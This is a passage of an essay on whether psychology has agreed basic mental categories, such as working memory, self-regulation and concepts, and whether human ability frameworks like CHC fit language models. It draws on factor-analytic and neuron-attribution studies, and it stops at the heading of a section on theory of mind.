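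If everyone involved gave up the term, several disagreements would survive, most of them factual. LeCun's complaint that AI systems can't plan or reason well is a claim about what they will get wrong, so his opponents can answer it with results. Critics who care about efficiency can measure how many examples or attempts a system needs to learn a new skill, and compare that with what a person needs. Someone who thinks Astra's abilities are patchier than its scores suggest can name the tasks they expect it to fail. Nguyen gives the example of models that can solve research-level mathematics but have answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9.

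Chen and colleagues recommend saying exactly which system a claim is about, which mostly ends the argument over the two harnesses. They distinguish a trained model from the same model with access to tools and other resources, so nobody has to decide which combination of model and harness is "the" Astra.

Once people agree on what a system can do, no factual question remains about whether to call it general intelligence. Suppose two people agree that a system outperforms most lawyers and programmers, learns more slowly than a child and can't run a kitchen. If one calls this AGI and the other doesn't, they are in the same position as Ishmael and the biologist. If a contract or a law used the term, someone would have to choose a definition, but they wouldn't learn anything about the system by choosing one.

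Green's prediction that no program would win consensus as truly intelligent has held so far, even for systems far more capable than any he could have tested in 1996. His explanation, that psychologists don't agree about what minds contain, fits some of the critics. Marcus has called language models "little more than autocomplete on steroids", the sort of dismissal Green expected from people who reject the assumptions behind a machine. But the explanation doesn't cover the whole disagreement about AGI, some of which is about what the systems will do next and some about how broad "general" has to be. Even if psychologists agreed on a complete list of mental kinds, people would still argue about how many of them a machine needs to count as AGI.

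## Whether psychology lacks agreed basic kinds

Psychology has no agreed list of basic kinds, but psychologists agree about some mental categories much more than others. The strength of Green's argument depends on how much they disagree about the categories people apply to machines. His main evidence in 1996 was that psychologists still argued about whether thoughts belong in their theories. Since then, neuroscientists have tried to match mental processes to parts of the brain, and psychologists have checked whether tests with the same name give similar results.

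### One brain region, many functions

To find out which part of the brain carries out a mental process, researchers usually scan people doing two tasks that are supposed to differ only in that process. For example, a volunteer might look at pictures, then look at pictures while pressing a button whenever a new one appears. Any extra brain activity during the second task should come from planning and making the button press. Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016), in *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies*, object that people who have to press a button probably also watch the pictures differently.

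Even a perfect comparison wouldn't show what a region is for. Researchers have found activity in the anterior insula, a patch of cortex folded deep into the side of the brain, when people feel pain, notice their own mistakes, process speech sounds or hold something in working memory. How much an active region reveals about the process behind it depends on how often the region is active anyway. Bayes' rule gives the probability:

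P(*M* | *A*) = P(*A* | *M*) × P(*M*) / P(*A*)

Here *M* is the mental process and *A* is activity in the region. Suppose that 20% of experiments involve working memory, and that a region is active in 90% of those. If the region is active in 25% of all experiments, activity there raises the probability that working memory is involved from 20% to 72%. If it is active in 75% of them, the probability rises only to 24%.

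The anterior insula is more like the second case. An analysis of a database of brain-scanning studies found that nearly every kind of task tends to activate it, though it was most strongly associated with switching between tasks and holding back a response.

Price and Friston (2005), in *Functional ontologies for cognition*, thought psychologists' categories might be the problem. Naming a picture, reading braille and judging whether two words rhyme seem to have little in common, yet they activate the same brain regions. What psychologists count as a single process can also involve different regions on different occasions. Price and Friston wanted a new list of mental functions, with labels general enough to cover everything a region does. Researchers could then predict the active region from the function, and vice versa. They could also describe any task within a single framework, as a combination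 of the functions of the regions it activates.

Price and Friston suggested the label "sensorimotor integration" for one brain region. In *Cognitive ontology and region- versus network-oriented analyses*, Klein replied that labels this abstract are unlikely to be cognitively interesting. Catching a ball and typing a letter both require sensorimotor integration, so a psychologist who learns that a task involves it has learned very little about how people do the task.

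The overlap between regions doesn't prove that the old categories are wrong. Tennis forehands are real, and coaches know a lot about them, though nobody expects to find a brain region for them. A process may also show up in the pattern of activity across the whole brain even when no single region is enough to identify it. Poldrack and Yarkoni describe a program, trained on some people's scans, that correctly identified which of eight tasks another person was doing more than 80% of the time.

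### Going round in circles

Suppose a neuroscientist wants to know whether people use the same ability to remember letters as to remember positions on a grid. She checks whether the same brain mechanism does both. No two mechanisms are exactly alike, so she has to decide which differences matter. She also has to decide where each mechanism ends. The eyes and the blood supply help people do the tasks, but she probably wants to treat them as background.

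She could make both decisions easily if she already knew what the ability was. A difference in how the brain represents letters and positions matters a great deal if the ability is rehearsing words silently, but not if it is storing information of any kind. But she was examining the mechanisms to find out whether there was one ability or two.

Physicists escaped a similar circle by using thermometers to correct theories of heat and vice versa, and neuroscientists can try to do the same. But they can't get a list of abilities from studying the brain alone, because they need some idea of the abilities to begin with.

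### Two tests of working memory

Working memory is one of psychology's most heavily studied constructs, and psychologists measure it in two main ways. In a complex span test, people try to remember a list while doing something else. They might check whether (2 × 1) + 3 = 6, see the word "dog", repeat this with other sums and words, and then recall the words in order. In an n-back test, people watch a long sequence and say whether each item matches the one a fixed number of steps earlier. In a three-back test, people may wrongly report a match at the second K in "T, K, W, K", because it matches the letter two steps back.

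Behavioural researchers have tended to measure working memory with complex span tests, while neuroscientists have preferred the n-back, partly because its timing suits a brain scanner. In *Complex span and n-back measures of working memory*, Redick and Lindsey (2013) combined results from 20 groups of people who had taken both tests. The average correlation was 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.24). If scores on both tests follow a bell curve, someone in the top half on one has only about a 56% chance of being in the top half on the other.

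The correlation was 0.32 when both tests used shapes or positions, and 0.14 when both used words, letters or numbers. Training studies also suggested that the tests draw on different things. People who practised one n-back test usually improved on others, but most studies found that they didn't improve on complex span. Redick and Lindsey concluded that researchers shouldn't treat the tests as interchangeable.

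### What a weak correlation means

Schmiedek, Lövdén and Lindenberger (2014), in *A task is a task is a task*, argued that two tests can both measure working memory and still barely correlate. A score also reflects luck, skill at that particular task and skill at that general type of test. If two tests each correlate at 0.45 with working memory and share nothing else, they will correlate with each other at 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20, which is the correlation Redick and Lindsey found.

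Schmiedek and colleagues gave nine working-memory tests of four types to 101 younger and 103 older adults. Among the younger adults, scores on a reading version of complex span and a numerical n-back correlated at 0.09, one of the weakest correlations. Correcting for measurement error raised it only to 0.11, so most of the difference between those tests was systematic. But a model with one general working-memory factor, meaning whatever all four types of test share, fitted all the results. This factor accounted for 71% of the differences in reasoning among younger adults and 83% among older ones.

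In *Which “working memory” are we talking about?* (2024), Burgoyne, Frank and Macnamara tested 1,272 people and compared what the complex span tests had in common with what the n-back tests had in common. This removes most of the measurement error and the quirks of single tests. The correlation between the two factors was 0.45. An earlier study by Schmiedek and others had found an almost perfect correlation, but with only 96 people. Burgoyne and colleagues point out that in that study only one of the three complex span tests was clearly related to the n-back, and that this test dominated the complex span factor.

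The two n-back tests in the new study had the same format, so their factor may partly measure skill at that format. But when Burgoyne and colleagues added other types of test to both factors, the correlation between them rose only to 0.57. Both original factors predicted fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, better than they predicted each other. Burgoyne and colleagues think complex span mostly requires people to hold on to information despite distraction, while the n-back mostly requires them to let go of outdated information. They admit that other theories also fit their results.

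It's now hard to maintain that the tests measure exactly the same thing. There could still be a broader ability behind both, as in the model that Schmiedek and colleagues proposed, and psychologists could reasonably call that "working memory". They could also keep the name for one of the narrower abilities. That choice is partly about wording, but better measurement has shown that there are at least two abilities.

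Many findings don't depend on how psychologists settle this. Scores on both n-back and complex span tests fall in old age, are lower in people with schizophrenia, and rise with scores on Raven's matrices. A researcher who confused the two types of test would still be right about ageing, but would be wrong to expect n-back training to improve complex span.

A weak correlation between tests is also weaker evidence about whether a process exists than it seems, because correlations depend on differences between people. If everybody had exactly the same working memory, two excellent tests of it wouldn't correlate at all. Nearly everyone shows the Stroop effect, for example, taking longer to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in green than when it is printed in red. Psychologists have found this effect many times, though they disagree about its cause, and it would still be real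 if Stroop scores predicted nothing else about a person.

### Self-regulation comes apart

Self-regulation, the ability to control one's behaviour for the sake of longer-term goals, is much less well established as a basic kind than working memory. Psychologists measure it with questionnaires about traits such as impulsiveness, and with tasks such as choosing between a small reward now and a larger one later, or stopping a key press when a signal appears. Many have linked it to health, education and income.

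Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (2019), in *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, recruited 522 people online, gave each of them 37 tasks and 22 questionnaires, and extracted 193 scores per person. Some of these measured other things, such as personality, so that the researchers could see whether self-regulation was distinct from them. Task scores correlated only weakly with questionnaire scores, and the researchers couldn't predict either from the other. If the tasks and questionnaires measured the same trait, people who looked impulsive on one should have looked impulsive on the other.

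They also tried to predict what people reported about their lives, including their drinking, smoking, weight, mental health and income. The questionnaires accounted for 10% of the differences between people on average, and 29% at best. The tasks accounted for 1% on average and 6% at best.

*The measurement of self-regulation in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study* notes that tasks like these often give unreliable scores. Such scores can't predict much. Eisenberg and colleagues reduced this problem by combining the task scores into five factors. When 150 people repeated the whole battery within four months, their factor scores were fairly stable. The factors still predicted almost nothing about people's lives, so unreliable scores can't fully explain why the tasks predict so little.

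The questionnaires' better results don't show that they measure self-regulation. A woman who drinks heavily may conclude that she's impulsive and say so on the questionnaire, which makes her answer an indirect report of her drinking. All the information about people's lives was also self-reported, which gives the questionnaires an advantage over the tasks.

Eisenberg and colleagues concluded that self-regulation isn't a coherent construct. They suggested it may be a label for many situations that have little in common except a conflict between a desire and a goal. They didn't deny that people have systems for weighing delayed rewards or detecting conflicts. Several of their task factors were easy to interpret, and reflected how fast people process information, how cautious they are before answering, and how much they discount future rewards.

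This study combined tests that psychologists usually study separately. Psychologists normally treat the time people need to stop a key press as a measure of inhibition, but here it fell into the same factor as the time people need to perceive something and respond. If the researchers had left out the measures of perception and response, they would probably have found an apparent "inhibition" factor and had no reason to doubt it.

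Agreeableness appeared as a factor only because the researchers had included a personality questionnaire that measures it. Even a list of mental traits derived from data therefore depends on what researchers thought to measure. The confusion over names has also continued. *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation*, a 2026 study of German primary-school children, reports that researchers still lack a common definition, use the same name for different skills and sometimes give different names to skills that largely overlap.

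### Is there such a thing as a concept?

In *Doing without Concepts* (2009), the philosopher Edouard Machery argued that "concept", one of psychology's central terms, doesn't name a single kind and that psychologists should stop using it.

Psychologists have had three main theories of what your concept of a dog is. It could be a prototype, which is a summary of what dogs are usually like, such as furry, four-legged and inclined to bark. It could be a set of memories of particular dogs. Or it could be something like a small theory, from which you infer that a dog remains a dog after somebody shaves it and paints it to look like a pig. Psychologists treated these as competing answers to one question, and good experiments supported each of them. Machery thought that you have all three, as separate bodies of knowledge about dogs that you acquire and use in different ways.

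If so, a discovery about prototypes gives psychologists no reason to think it also holds for theories, and they can say little about concepts in general. Machery thought that continuing to use the word "concept" encourages psychologists to keep asking which theory of concepts is right.

One reply is that a category can have different subtypes and still be useful. Bicycles and lorries work very differently, but town planners can say a good deal about vehicles. Whether "concept" is useful in the same way depends on whether psychologists can find generalisations that cover all three sorts of knowledge. A first example would be that people can combine "dog" with "purple" to think about purple dogs, whichever sort of knowledge they are using.

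### Khalidi's causal networks

The philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi thinks that "concept" does name a real kind. In *Cognitive Kinds*, the opening chapter of *Cognitive Ontology*, Khalidi (2023) describes kinds as "nodes in causal networks". A property or set of properties is a kind if it has systematic causal connections with many other properties. These connections explain why findings about some members of a kind hold for the rest.

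Like Fodor, Khalidi thinks that a mental kind can be real without matching any one structure in the brain. He doesn't think the members of a kind must all share an inner structure or a set of features, so the overlap that troubled Price and Friston counts much less against mental kinds.

Episodic memory, the ability to remember events from one's own life, is one of Khalidi's cases. A memory of your first day at school comes from something that happened to you, and it feels like reliving the day. Either feature can occur without the other. You might vividly "remember" something that actually happened to your brother, or know about your first day without any sense of having been there. Critics can therefore ask whether psychologists have lumped two things together.

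Figdor (2023), in *Muhammad Ali Khalidi’s Cognitive Ontology*, explains that Khalidi answers by describing how the two features of episodic memory could have evolved together because each made the other more useful. If they did, their connection is causal and episodic memory is a single kind. This argument is weaker than the rest of his account, since showing how something could have evolved is little evidence that it did. Experiments on when the two features occur together, and what happens when they don't, would be more convincing.

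Khalidi thinks that heuristics, or mental rules of thumb, are too varied to be a kind, although one of them, the tendency to favour one's own side of an argument, does qualify. He also accepts innateness as a kind because, he argues, traits people don't learn also tend to appear early and in every culture, and causal connections explain this. Figdor is unconvinced, arguing that some of the supposed causes and effects are just opposite ends of the same scale. For example, needing very little information to acquire a trait is much the same as not learning it, so one can't cause the other. She thinks the properties form a cluster only for people who already believe in innate abilities.

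She also objects that Khalidi gives no principled way to decide which causal networks count as kinds. She thinks his account may help justify categories that psychologists already accept, but won't help them discover new ones. That makes it less useful for settling disputes, because anyone can draw a diagram of causal links between the properties they care about, but those links still have to hold up in experiments.

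### A language of thought across psychology

Another argument against Green's premise comes from people who think that Fodor was right about the language of thought. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, in *The Best Game in Town*, list six properties of a language-like system of mental symbols:

1. It has separate parts. You can delete "square" from "That is a pink square object" and leave "pink", but in a picture of a pink square the same marks show the colour and the shape.
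2. The parts stay the same when they change roles, as "John" does in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John".
3. It can apply a description to something and produce a thought that is true or false, such as "Mary is tall".
4. It has symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if".
5. People and animals can use it to draw conclusions automatically, without relying on a spoken language.
6. Its symbols can stand for a category like "bottle" without specifying any particular shape or colour.

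If the language of thought is a natural kind, finding some of these properties in a mental system should make it more likely that the others are there too. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues say that this pattern appears in findings on object perception, reasoning in infants and animals, computer models of cognition, and the quick, intuitive judgements of adults. They chose areas that seem unlike language because evidence from these would be harder to explain away. Researchers in these fields mostly worked independently, so if their results do fit the same pattern, it is unlikely to come from a test favoured by one school of researchers.

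Quilty-Dunn and colleagues tried to make the strongest case for the hypothesis, so their survey isn't a neutral count of the evidence. They also say that perhaps none of the six properties is essential, that other formats such as mental images exist, and that there may be several languages of thought, each with only some of the properties. These concessions are sensible, but they make it harder to say what would refute the hypothesis. The best test would be to choose a mental system where researchers have found two of the properties, predict that it has the rest, and report failures as well as successes.

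Green's premise is that psychologists don't agree on what the basic mental kinds are. That could be true even if Khalidi and Quilty-Dunn and colleagues are right that some mental kinds exist. Khalidi and Figdor disagree about innateness, and Quilty-Dunn and colleagues say there is no consensus about the format of thought. Their work still suggests that evidence could produce more agreement, so the disagreement seems more like a sign of an unfinished science than a permanent obstacle.

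### Memory and understanding

Green's premise is true of self-regulation and probably of concepts, but only partly true of memory. The everyday word "memory" covers several abilities, but psychologists have separated some of them with evidence that different schools accept. For instance, some patients with amnesia get better at a new skill each day while insisting that they have never tried it before. Psychologists therefore have to distinguish learning a skill from remembering having practiced it, whatever their theory of memory. The dispute over working memory is also fairly narrow, because both sides use the same tests and accept most of the same correlations. They disagree about how to model what the tests share.

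Psychology's best-established categories are mostly narrower than the ones people use in conversation. For example, psychologists can measure how steeply someone discounts future rewards, or how well they remember a list despite distraction, and expect a similar result when they test that person again.

Understanding differs from memory in being a real achievement that many processes make possible, like a tennis forehand. To follow a story, a reader has to know the words, keep track of the characters and work out what the author has left unsaid. Psychologists developed complex span tests after finding that simpler memory tests didn't predict how well people understood what they read. They used memory to explain understanding, and nobody took the results to show that understanding was a basic part of the mind.

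Psychologists could therefore complete their list of basic kinds without including understanding, but they would still need to say which of the processes behind understanding are essential to it and which merely help. If a doctor asks whether a patient's memory is intact, a psychologist can ask which kind of memory the doctor means and has established tests for several. But to say whether the patient understands, the psychologist first has to ask what the patient is supposed to understand and what the doctor would accept as a sign of it.

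## Whether categories of human ability fit AI systems

A category of ability can work well for people and badly for machines. A psychologist who learns that a man is unusually good with words can guess that his memory is also better than average, because the two usually go together in people. They may not go together in a system that learned language differently. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, describe language models that do well on difficult reasoning tests but are unreliable at counting and at simple operations on symbols. They call this "ability inversion". Someone relying on the human pattern would expect a model that can answer the hard questions to answer the easy ones too.

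### Scoring machines on a human list

Most intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model of human abilities. Psychologists built it over more than a century by giving people many tests and applying factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying variables that would explain why some scores rise and fall together. The model has three levels. Narrow abilities, such as tracing a path through a maze, are grouped into about 16 broad abilities, such as visual processing, and general intelligence is at the top.

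*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the CHC model to define artificial general intelligence as an AI with at least the range and level of mental abilities of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the model, gives each ten points, and describes tasks for each that anyone can try on a system. Its co-authors include Kevin McGrew, who has written much of the recent work on the CHC model, and Gary Marcus, a critic of language models. People who disagree about what language models are can evidently still agree on which abilities to test.

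| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

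Both models are now old, but the table still shows where the human list fits awkwardly, as it does for speed. GPT-5 earned its three points for reading, writing and doing simple sums quickly. It got nothing for the other seven tests, which include reacting to a signal and drawing circles with a mouse. A person who scored 3 out of 10 would probably be rather slow at most of these tasks. GPT-5 is very fast at some and fails the rest, so readers can't use its score to predict how it would do on a new test of speed.

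Memory raises a different problem. Neither model could store new long-term memories, so an address that a user mentioned in the morning was lost by the afternoon. Engineers compensate by feeding the model very long records of earlier events or giving it a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", because a strength in one area hides a weakness in another. People keep notes too, but a psychologist can test their memory by taking the notes away. It's less clear what to remove when testing a model that nobody uses without its files. ARC Prize and OpenAI similarly disagreed about which harness gave GPT-6 Astra a fair test.

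Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to giving every ability the same weight. A system that scored 90% on speed would get nine points even if it couldn't retain anything from one session to the next, and Reynolds doubts that such a system would be generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a total score of 90 could hide complete amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. They also say that other weights would be reasonable. Although the weights are a matter of choice, it is a factual question whether these ten headings group together tasks that are similar for a machine.

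### Adapting the list

Fang and colleagues published a longer list in July 2026, with 14 areas of ability and 91 subskills. They adapted it to language models from textbooks on human cognition. They dropped fine motor control because nothing in a language model's behaviour corresponds to it. They kept categories that refer to experience or motivation only where these show up in observable behaviour. "Perception", for instance, means taking in and organising input, whether or not the system experiences anything.

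They also divided some human categories and added others. They split language into two areas, one for what words and sentences mean and one for using them appropriately in context. They gave cultural competence and moral reasoning their own areas because people use models in situations where these matter. That is a sensible reason to test moral reasoning separately, but it isn't evidence that moral reasoning is a separate ability in a model.

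The list has three layers, with perception, attention and memory at the bottom, reasoning and language in the middle, and abilities such as planning and creativity at the top. Fang and colleagues assigned each ability to a layer based on how early it develops in children and which other abilities it supports. They say that a 2026 framework by Burnell and others also separates basic faculties from composite ones, but doesn't use child development to order them. Ability inversion is a reason to doubt that the human order holds for models, and Fang and colleagues don't claim that it does. They present the links between layers as hypotheses for others to test.

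Their list is already useful as a catalogue. They used it to sort 15,934 papers about language models and found that 22.3% directly studied the meaning of language and 21.3% studied reasoning, while six of the 14 areas each appeared in fewer than 2%. A catalogue can reveal such gaps even if its categories don't match real divisions between abilities. But to draw conclusions from one test about another, testers need models that are good at one ability under a heading to tend to be good at the others.

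### Three factors or one?

Researchers can check whether categories of human ability fit AI systems by applying factor analysis to models instead of people. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). Comprehension accounted for 33% of the differences between models, language modelling for 31% and reasoning for 17%. Together they accounted for 82%, which differs from the sum of these figures because of rounding.

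With so few models, the statistical fit was poor, at 0.70 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.95. A second method, better suited to small samples, produced much the same three groups. The evidence for the groups' names is weaker than the evidence for the groups themselves. Two tasks meant to test deductive reasoning were only weakly related to the "reasoning" factor, while TruthfulQA, which Burnell had classified beforehand as a test of knowledge, was among the tasks most strongly related to it.

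The best reason to think these factors are distinct is that they respond differently to training. Models with instruction tuning (extra training in following instructions) tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50). If reasoning and language modelling were the same ability, they shouldn't move in opposite directions. Language modelling isn't on the CHC list, so an evaluator who used only human categories would have missed one of the three factors.

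Ilić and Gignac (2024) tested the human categories more directly in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They predicted that 12 tests would divide into four of the CHC model's broad abilities: reasoning about new problems, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. The prediction failed when they checked it with 591 models. The calculation gave two of the four abilities negative variation of their own, which is impossible. A structure with one general factor, which accounted for 65.6% of the differences, and a smaller factor that combined knowledge with reading fitted much better.

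In people, a general factor usually accounts for 40–50% of the variation in test scores. Scores on different tests also correlated more strongly among models, averaging 0.73, compared with 0.45–0.50 among people. Part of the gap may come from the tests, since none of the 12 involved pictures or shapes and some had thousands of questions, which makes scores very reliable. But when Ilić and Gignac looked only at the six shortest tests, the average correlation was still 0.63.

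*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports the same pattern in newer data. Across 156 models and ten benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 75% of the differences in scores. The paper treats this partly as a flaw in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. Burnell and colleagues may have found more factors because their tasks included predicting raw text, which the popular benchmarks leave out.

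Psychologists have long used "general intelligence" to mean a general factor of this kind. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without reference to that definition, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. A general factor in language models shows that the same models tend to do well on everything. It doesn't show how close any of them is to a human being, since researchers have also found general factors in dogs and deer.

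### Size as a hidden cause

Scale could produce a general factor in language models, much as age makes shoe size correlate with reading ability in children. Larger models trained on more text do better at almost everything, so a model that does better at law will usually also do better at algebra, even if the two abilities share no mechanism.

The arithmetic is the same as for the two working-memory tests. Two skills that each correlated at 0.85 with scale, and shared nothing else, would correlate with each other at

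0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72

which is almost exactly the average that Ilić and Gignac found. No shared ability is needed to produce it.

Model size, as Ilić and Gignac measured it, explains only part of the correlation between tests. The number of parameters in a model (the values that training adjusts) correlated at only 0.54 with the general factor. Even if every test correlated that strongly with parameter count, parameter count alone would make two tests correlate at just 0.29. But parameter count is a crude measure of scale. Two models with seven billion parameters may have learned from very different amounts of text, and Ilić and Gignac didn't know the amount for enough models to include it. Many public models are also modified versions of others. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed the near-copies, but related models that remained could still share strengths and weaknesses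 because they learned from the same text.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) tried to separate scale from ability. He argues that ordinary factor analysis suits people because human populations have nothing like the regular improvement that AI developers get by making models larger. He therefore used a statistical model in which size affects a system's capabilities and the capabilities affect its scores, with some allowance for error. It fitted results from a public leaderboard better than ordinary factor analysis did, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on held-out tests more accurately than a method based on scaling alone.

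This is good evidence that the dominant factor in such data mostly reflects scale. It doesn't quite rule out a general ability, because greater size might produce one. Similarly, removing the effect of age from children's test scores would also remove a lot of real intellectual growth. Researchers could investigate by training models of the same size on different material. If extra training in algebra improved a model's legal reasoning, the two abilities would have something in common besides size. If it improved only algebra, a general score would be only a convenient summary.

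Shared training data could have a similar effect. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor represents achievement, meaning how much a model has learned from its training, or intelligence, meaning how well it copes with something new. Psychologists have had a related argument about why human test scores correlate. Some think it is because difficult tasks need several abilities at once, and any two tasks are likely to need some of the same ones. Even in people, then, finding a strong general factor wouldn't show what produces it.

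### Rating what a task demands

A factor also depends on which models exist at the time of the analysis. Evaluators can reduce this problem by describing what each task requires. Burnell classified all 27 tasks by the main ability they seemed to need before looking for factors, and tasks with the same label generally had the strongest correlations. Burnell and colleagues suggest that estimates of a model's abilities could predict its performance on an untried task if evaluators know what the task requires. If summarising a long contract needs a lot of comprehension and little arithmetic, a model that is strong in comprehension should do it well whatever its score in mathematics.

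An evaluator can use the same descriptions for people and machines without assuming that they have the same underlying abilities. But people tend to rate a task by what it would demand of a person. A puzzle that takes a person ten minutes of reasoning requires none from a model that has memorised the answer. TruthfulQA shows that even an expert can group a task differently from how models' results group it. Burnell was also the only person classifying the tasks and gave each just one main ability, though many need several. A more careful scheme would have several raters score each task on several scales. Its value would depend on how well the ratings predicted success on new tasks, and raters could use repeated wrong predictions to identify the scales that don't suit machines.

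### Human divisions inside models

Factor analysis compares models with one another, so it can't show whether a single model uses different parts of its network for arithmetic and grammar, as people use different parts of the brain. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, August 2026) reported that large models do.

*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) starts from divisions that neuroscientists have found in people. It distinguishes formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional linguistic competence, which is the ability to use language in the world and also requires reasoning, knowledge and social skill. Some people who have lost almost all their language after a stroke can still play chess and do arithmetic. Brain scans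 also suggest that people use largely separate networks for formal reasoning, reasoning about physical objects and reasoning about other people's minds.

Han and colleagues chose 46 tasks: eight on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine on physical reasoning and nine on social reasoning. For each task they wrote pairs of questions that differed slightly but had different answers. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", for example, and "The key on the table" with "is". They then gave every neuron in the relevant layers a score:

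attribution = (*z*₁ − *z*₂) × ∂*L*/∂*z*

Here *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the neuron's activity on the two versions of the question, and *L* measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the wrong one. The last term is how much that preference changes when the neuron's activity changes. A neuron gets a high score only if it responds to the difference between "key" and "keys" and that response affects the choice of verb. Han and colleagues did this in six models with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they kept the top 0.1% of neurons, which was about 1,300 to 2,500 depending on the model.

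The overlap between two tasks was the number of neurons they shared divided by the number that either used. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same area and 3.0% for tasks in different areas. If each task used 2,000 neurons, tasks in the same area would share about 460 and tasks in different areas about 120. Two sets of that size picked at random from two million neurons would share about two, so the areas are distinct but still overlap more than chance would predict. When a program sorted the tasks into four groups using only the overlaps, its groups were close to the human categories, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

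To check that these neurons mattered, Han and colleagues took the top neurons for one task and, while the model was doing another task, set those neurons' activity to what it would have been on the other version of the question. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same area and 2.5 points when they didn't. The separation was clearest for language, where accuracy fell by 20.4 points on other language tasks and less than half a point elsewhere. It was weakest for social reasoning, where accuracy fell by 7.9 points on other social tasks and 2.0 points elsewhere, a difference that could be due to chance.

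The method may have merely detected that questions about feelings use different words from questions about floating and sinking. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on GPT-2, a small early model that can do the language tasks but not the reasoning ones. The analysis separated language from everything else but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning, though the questions were the same. They also sorted the tasks by how similar the questions were in wording or meaning, and the best of these methods scored only 0.39. Similarity probably still explains some of the result. When they controlled for similarity of meaning between whole sentences, the link between area and overlap was about a third as strong as when they used cruder measures of similarity. Seven of the nine physical tasks also shared the same question format.

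The study leaves important things untested. Many of the 46 tasks have never been given to people in a brain scanner, so Han and colleagues assigned them to human networks according to what those networks generally do. They looked only at activity just before the answer, and only at questions the models got right. The separation also fades when they include less important neurons. With the top 5%, overlap within an area was only 1.4 times the overlap between areas. They didn't test working memory, self-regulation or concepts, the sort of categories psychologists disagree about. The human divisions that reappeared were broad and already well supported.

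### Convergence or inheritance?

Bats and whales evolved echolocation separately, which suggests that it is a good way to find things in the dark. Han and colleagues interpret their results similarly. If brains and language models arrived at the same divisions by very different routes, those divisions may be a general feature of intelligent systems. Nothing in a language model's training rewards it for using fewer neurons, so its specialisation is hard to explain as a way to save energy, which is a popular explanation for specialised brain areas. Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation prevents interference. To predict the next word near the end of a detective novel, a model may have to work out who could have committed the crime, why they would want to, and whether the bullet could have come through the window. If the same neurons handled all of this, the calculations might interfere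 with one another, and learning more about motives might damage what the model had learned about how bullets travel.

The comparison with echolocation is weak because whales didn't learn to echolocate from bats, whereas language models learn from text written by people, whose minds were already divided in this way. That text is already partly sorted, with sums in textbooks and feelings in novels. Mahowald and colleagues point out that people convey so much of their knowledge and reasoning through language that a model can pick up a good deal of it from language alone. On this reading, we should expect to find human categories in a language model, just as we expect to find English grammar.

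GPT-2 is some evidence against the simplest form of this explanation. It also learned from human text and could represent the meanings of words about people and objects, yet it didn't separate social from physical reasoning. The separation seems to appear along with the ability to do the tasks. But the larger models were trained on far more human text, including many more examples of people reasoning, so they had more opportunity to learn the separation from it.

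Han and colleagues cite other evidence from a network trained on photographs, with no text, to recognise both faces and objects. It developed a separate part for each task, although nobody designed it to. This supports the idea that specialisation is a common result of learning several different tasks. It doesn't show that language, logic, physics and other minds are the natural divisions, because the researchers chose the tasks in that experiment.

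The divisions could also come from the tasks themselves. Adding numbers and predicting how someone will feel after losing a competition may require different calculations, so any system able to do both would use largely different parts for them. The categories would then be a way to sort problems for both machines and people, but they wouldn't show that the two solve those problems in the same way. A language model can use largely different parts for arithmetic and grammar, as people do, and still add 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with a separately calculated last digit. Mira, who expects many parallels between models and people, can count the divisions as one. Jonas can reply that two hospitals can have the same departments and still treat their patients quite differently.

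Researchers could test the inheritance explanation by training models on material that people didn't write, such as records of simulated objects and of simulated creatures pursuing goals. If those models also separated physical from social reasoning, human text couldn't be the reason. If they didn't, evaluators would have reason to apply human categories to language models but not to systems trained in other ways. An inherited category can still accurately describe the systems that inherited it. Han and colleagues propose using language models to predict which brain network a new task will engage, then scanning people to check the predictions. Accurate predictions would show that discoveries about models apply to people too, at least for that category, whatever its origin.

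## Whether more testing has narrowed the disputes: theory of mind, reasoning and the mirror test

If better tests can end disputes about minds, the most tested disputes should be narrowing. Three have run long enough to check: whether language models have a theory of mind, whether they reason, and whether a small fish recognises itself in a mirror. When a result contradicts someone's view, she can change what she expects to happen next, in which case she has learned something about the system. She can also change what she counts as having the ability, either because she has learned something about the test or only to protect her opinion.

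### The popcorn bag

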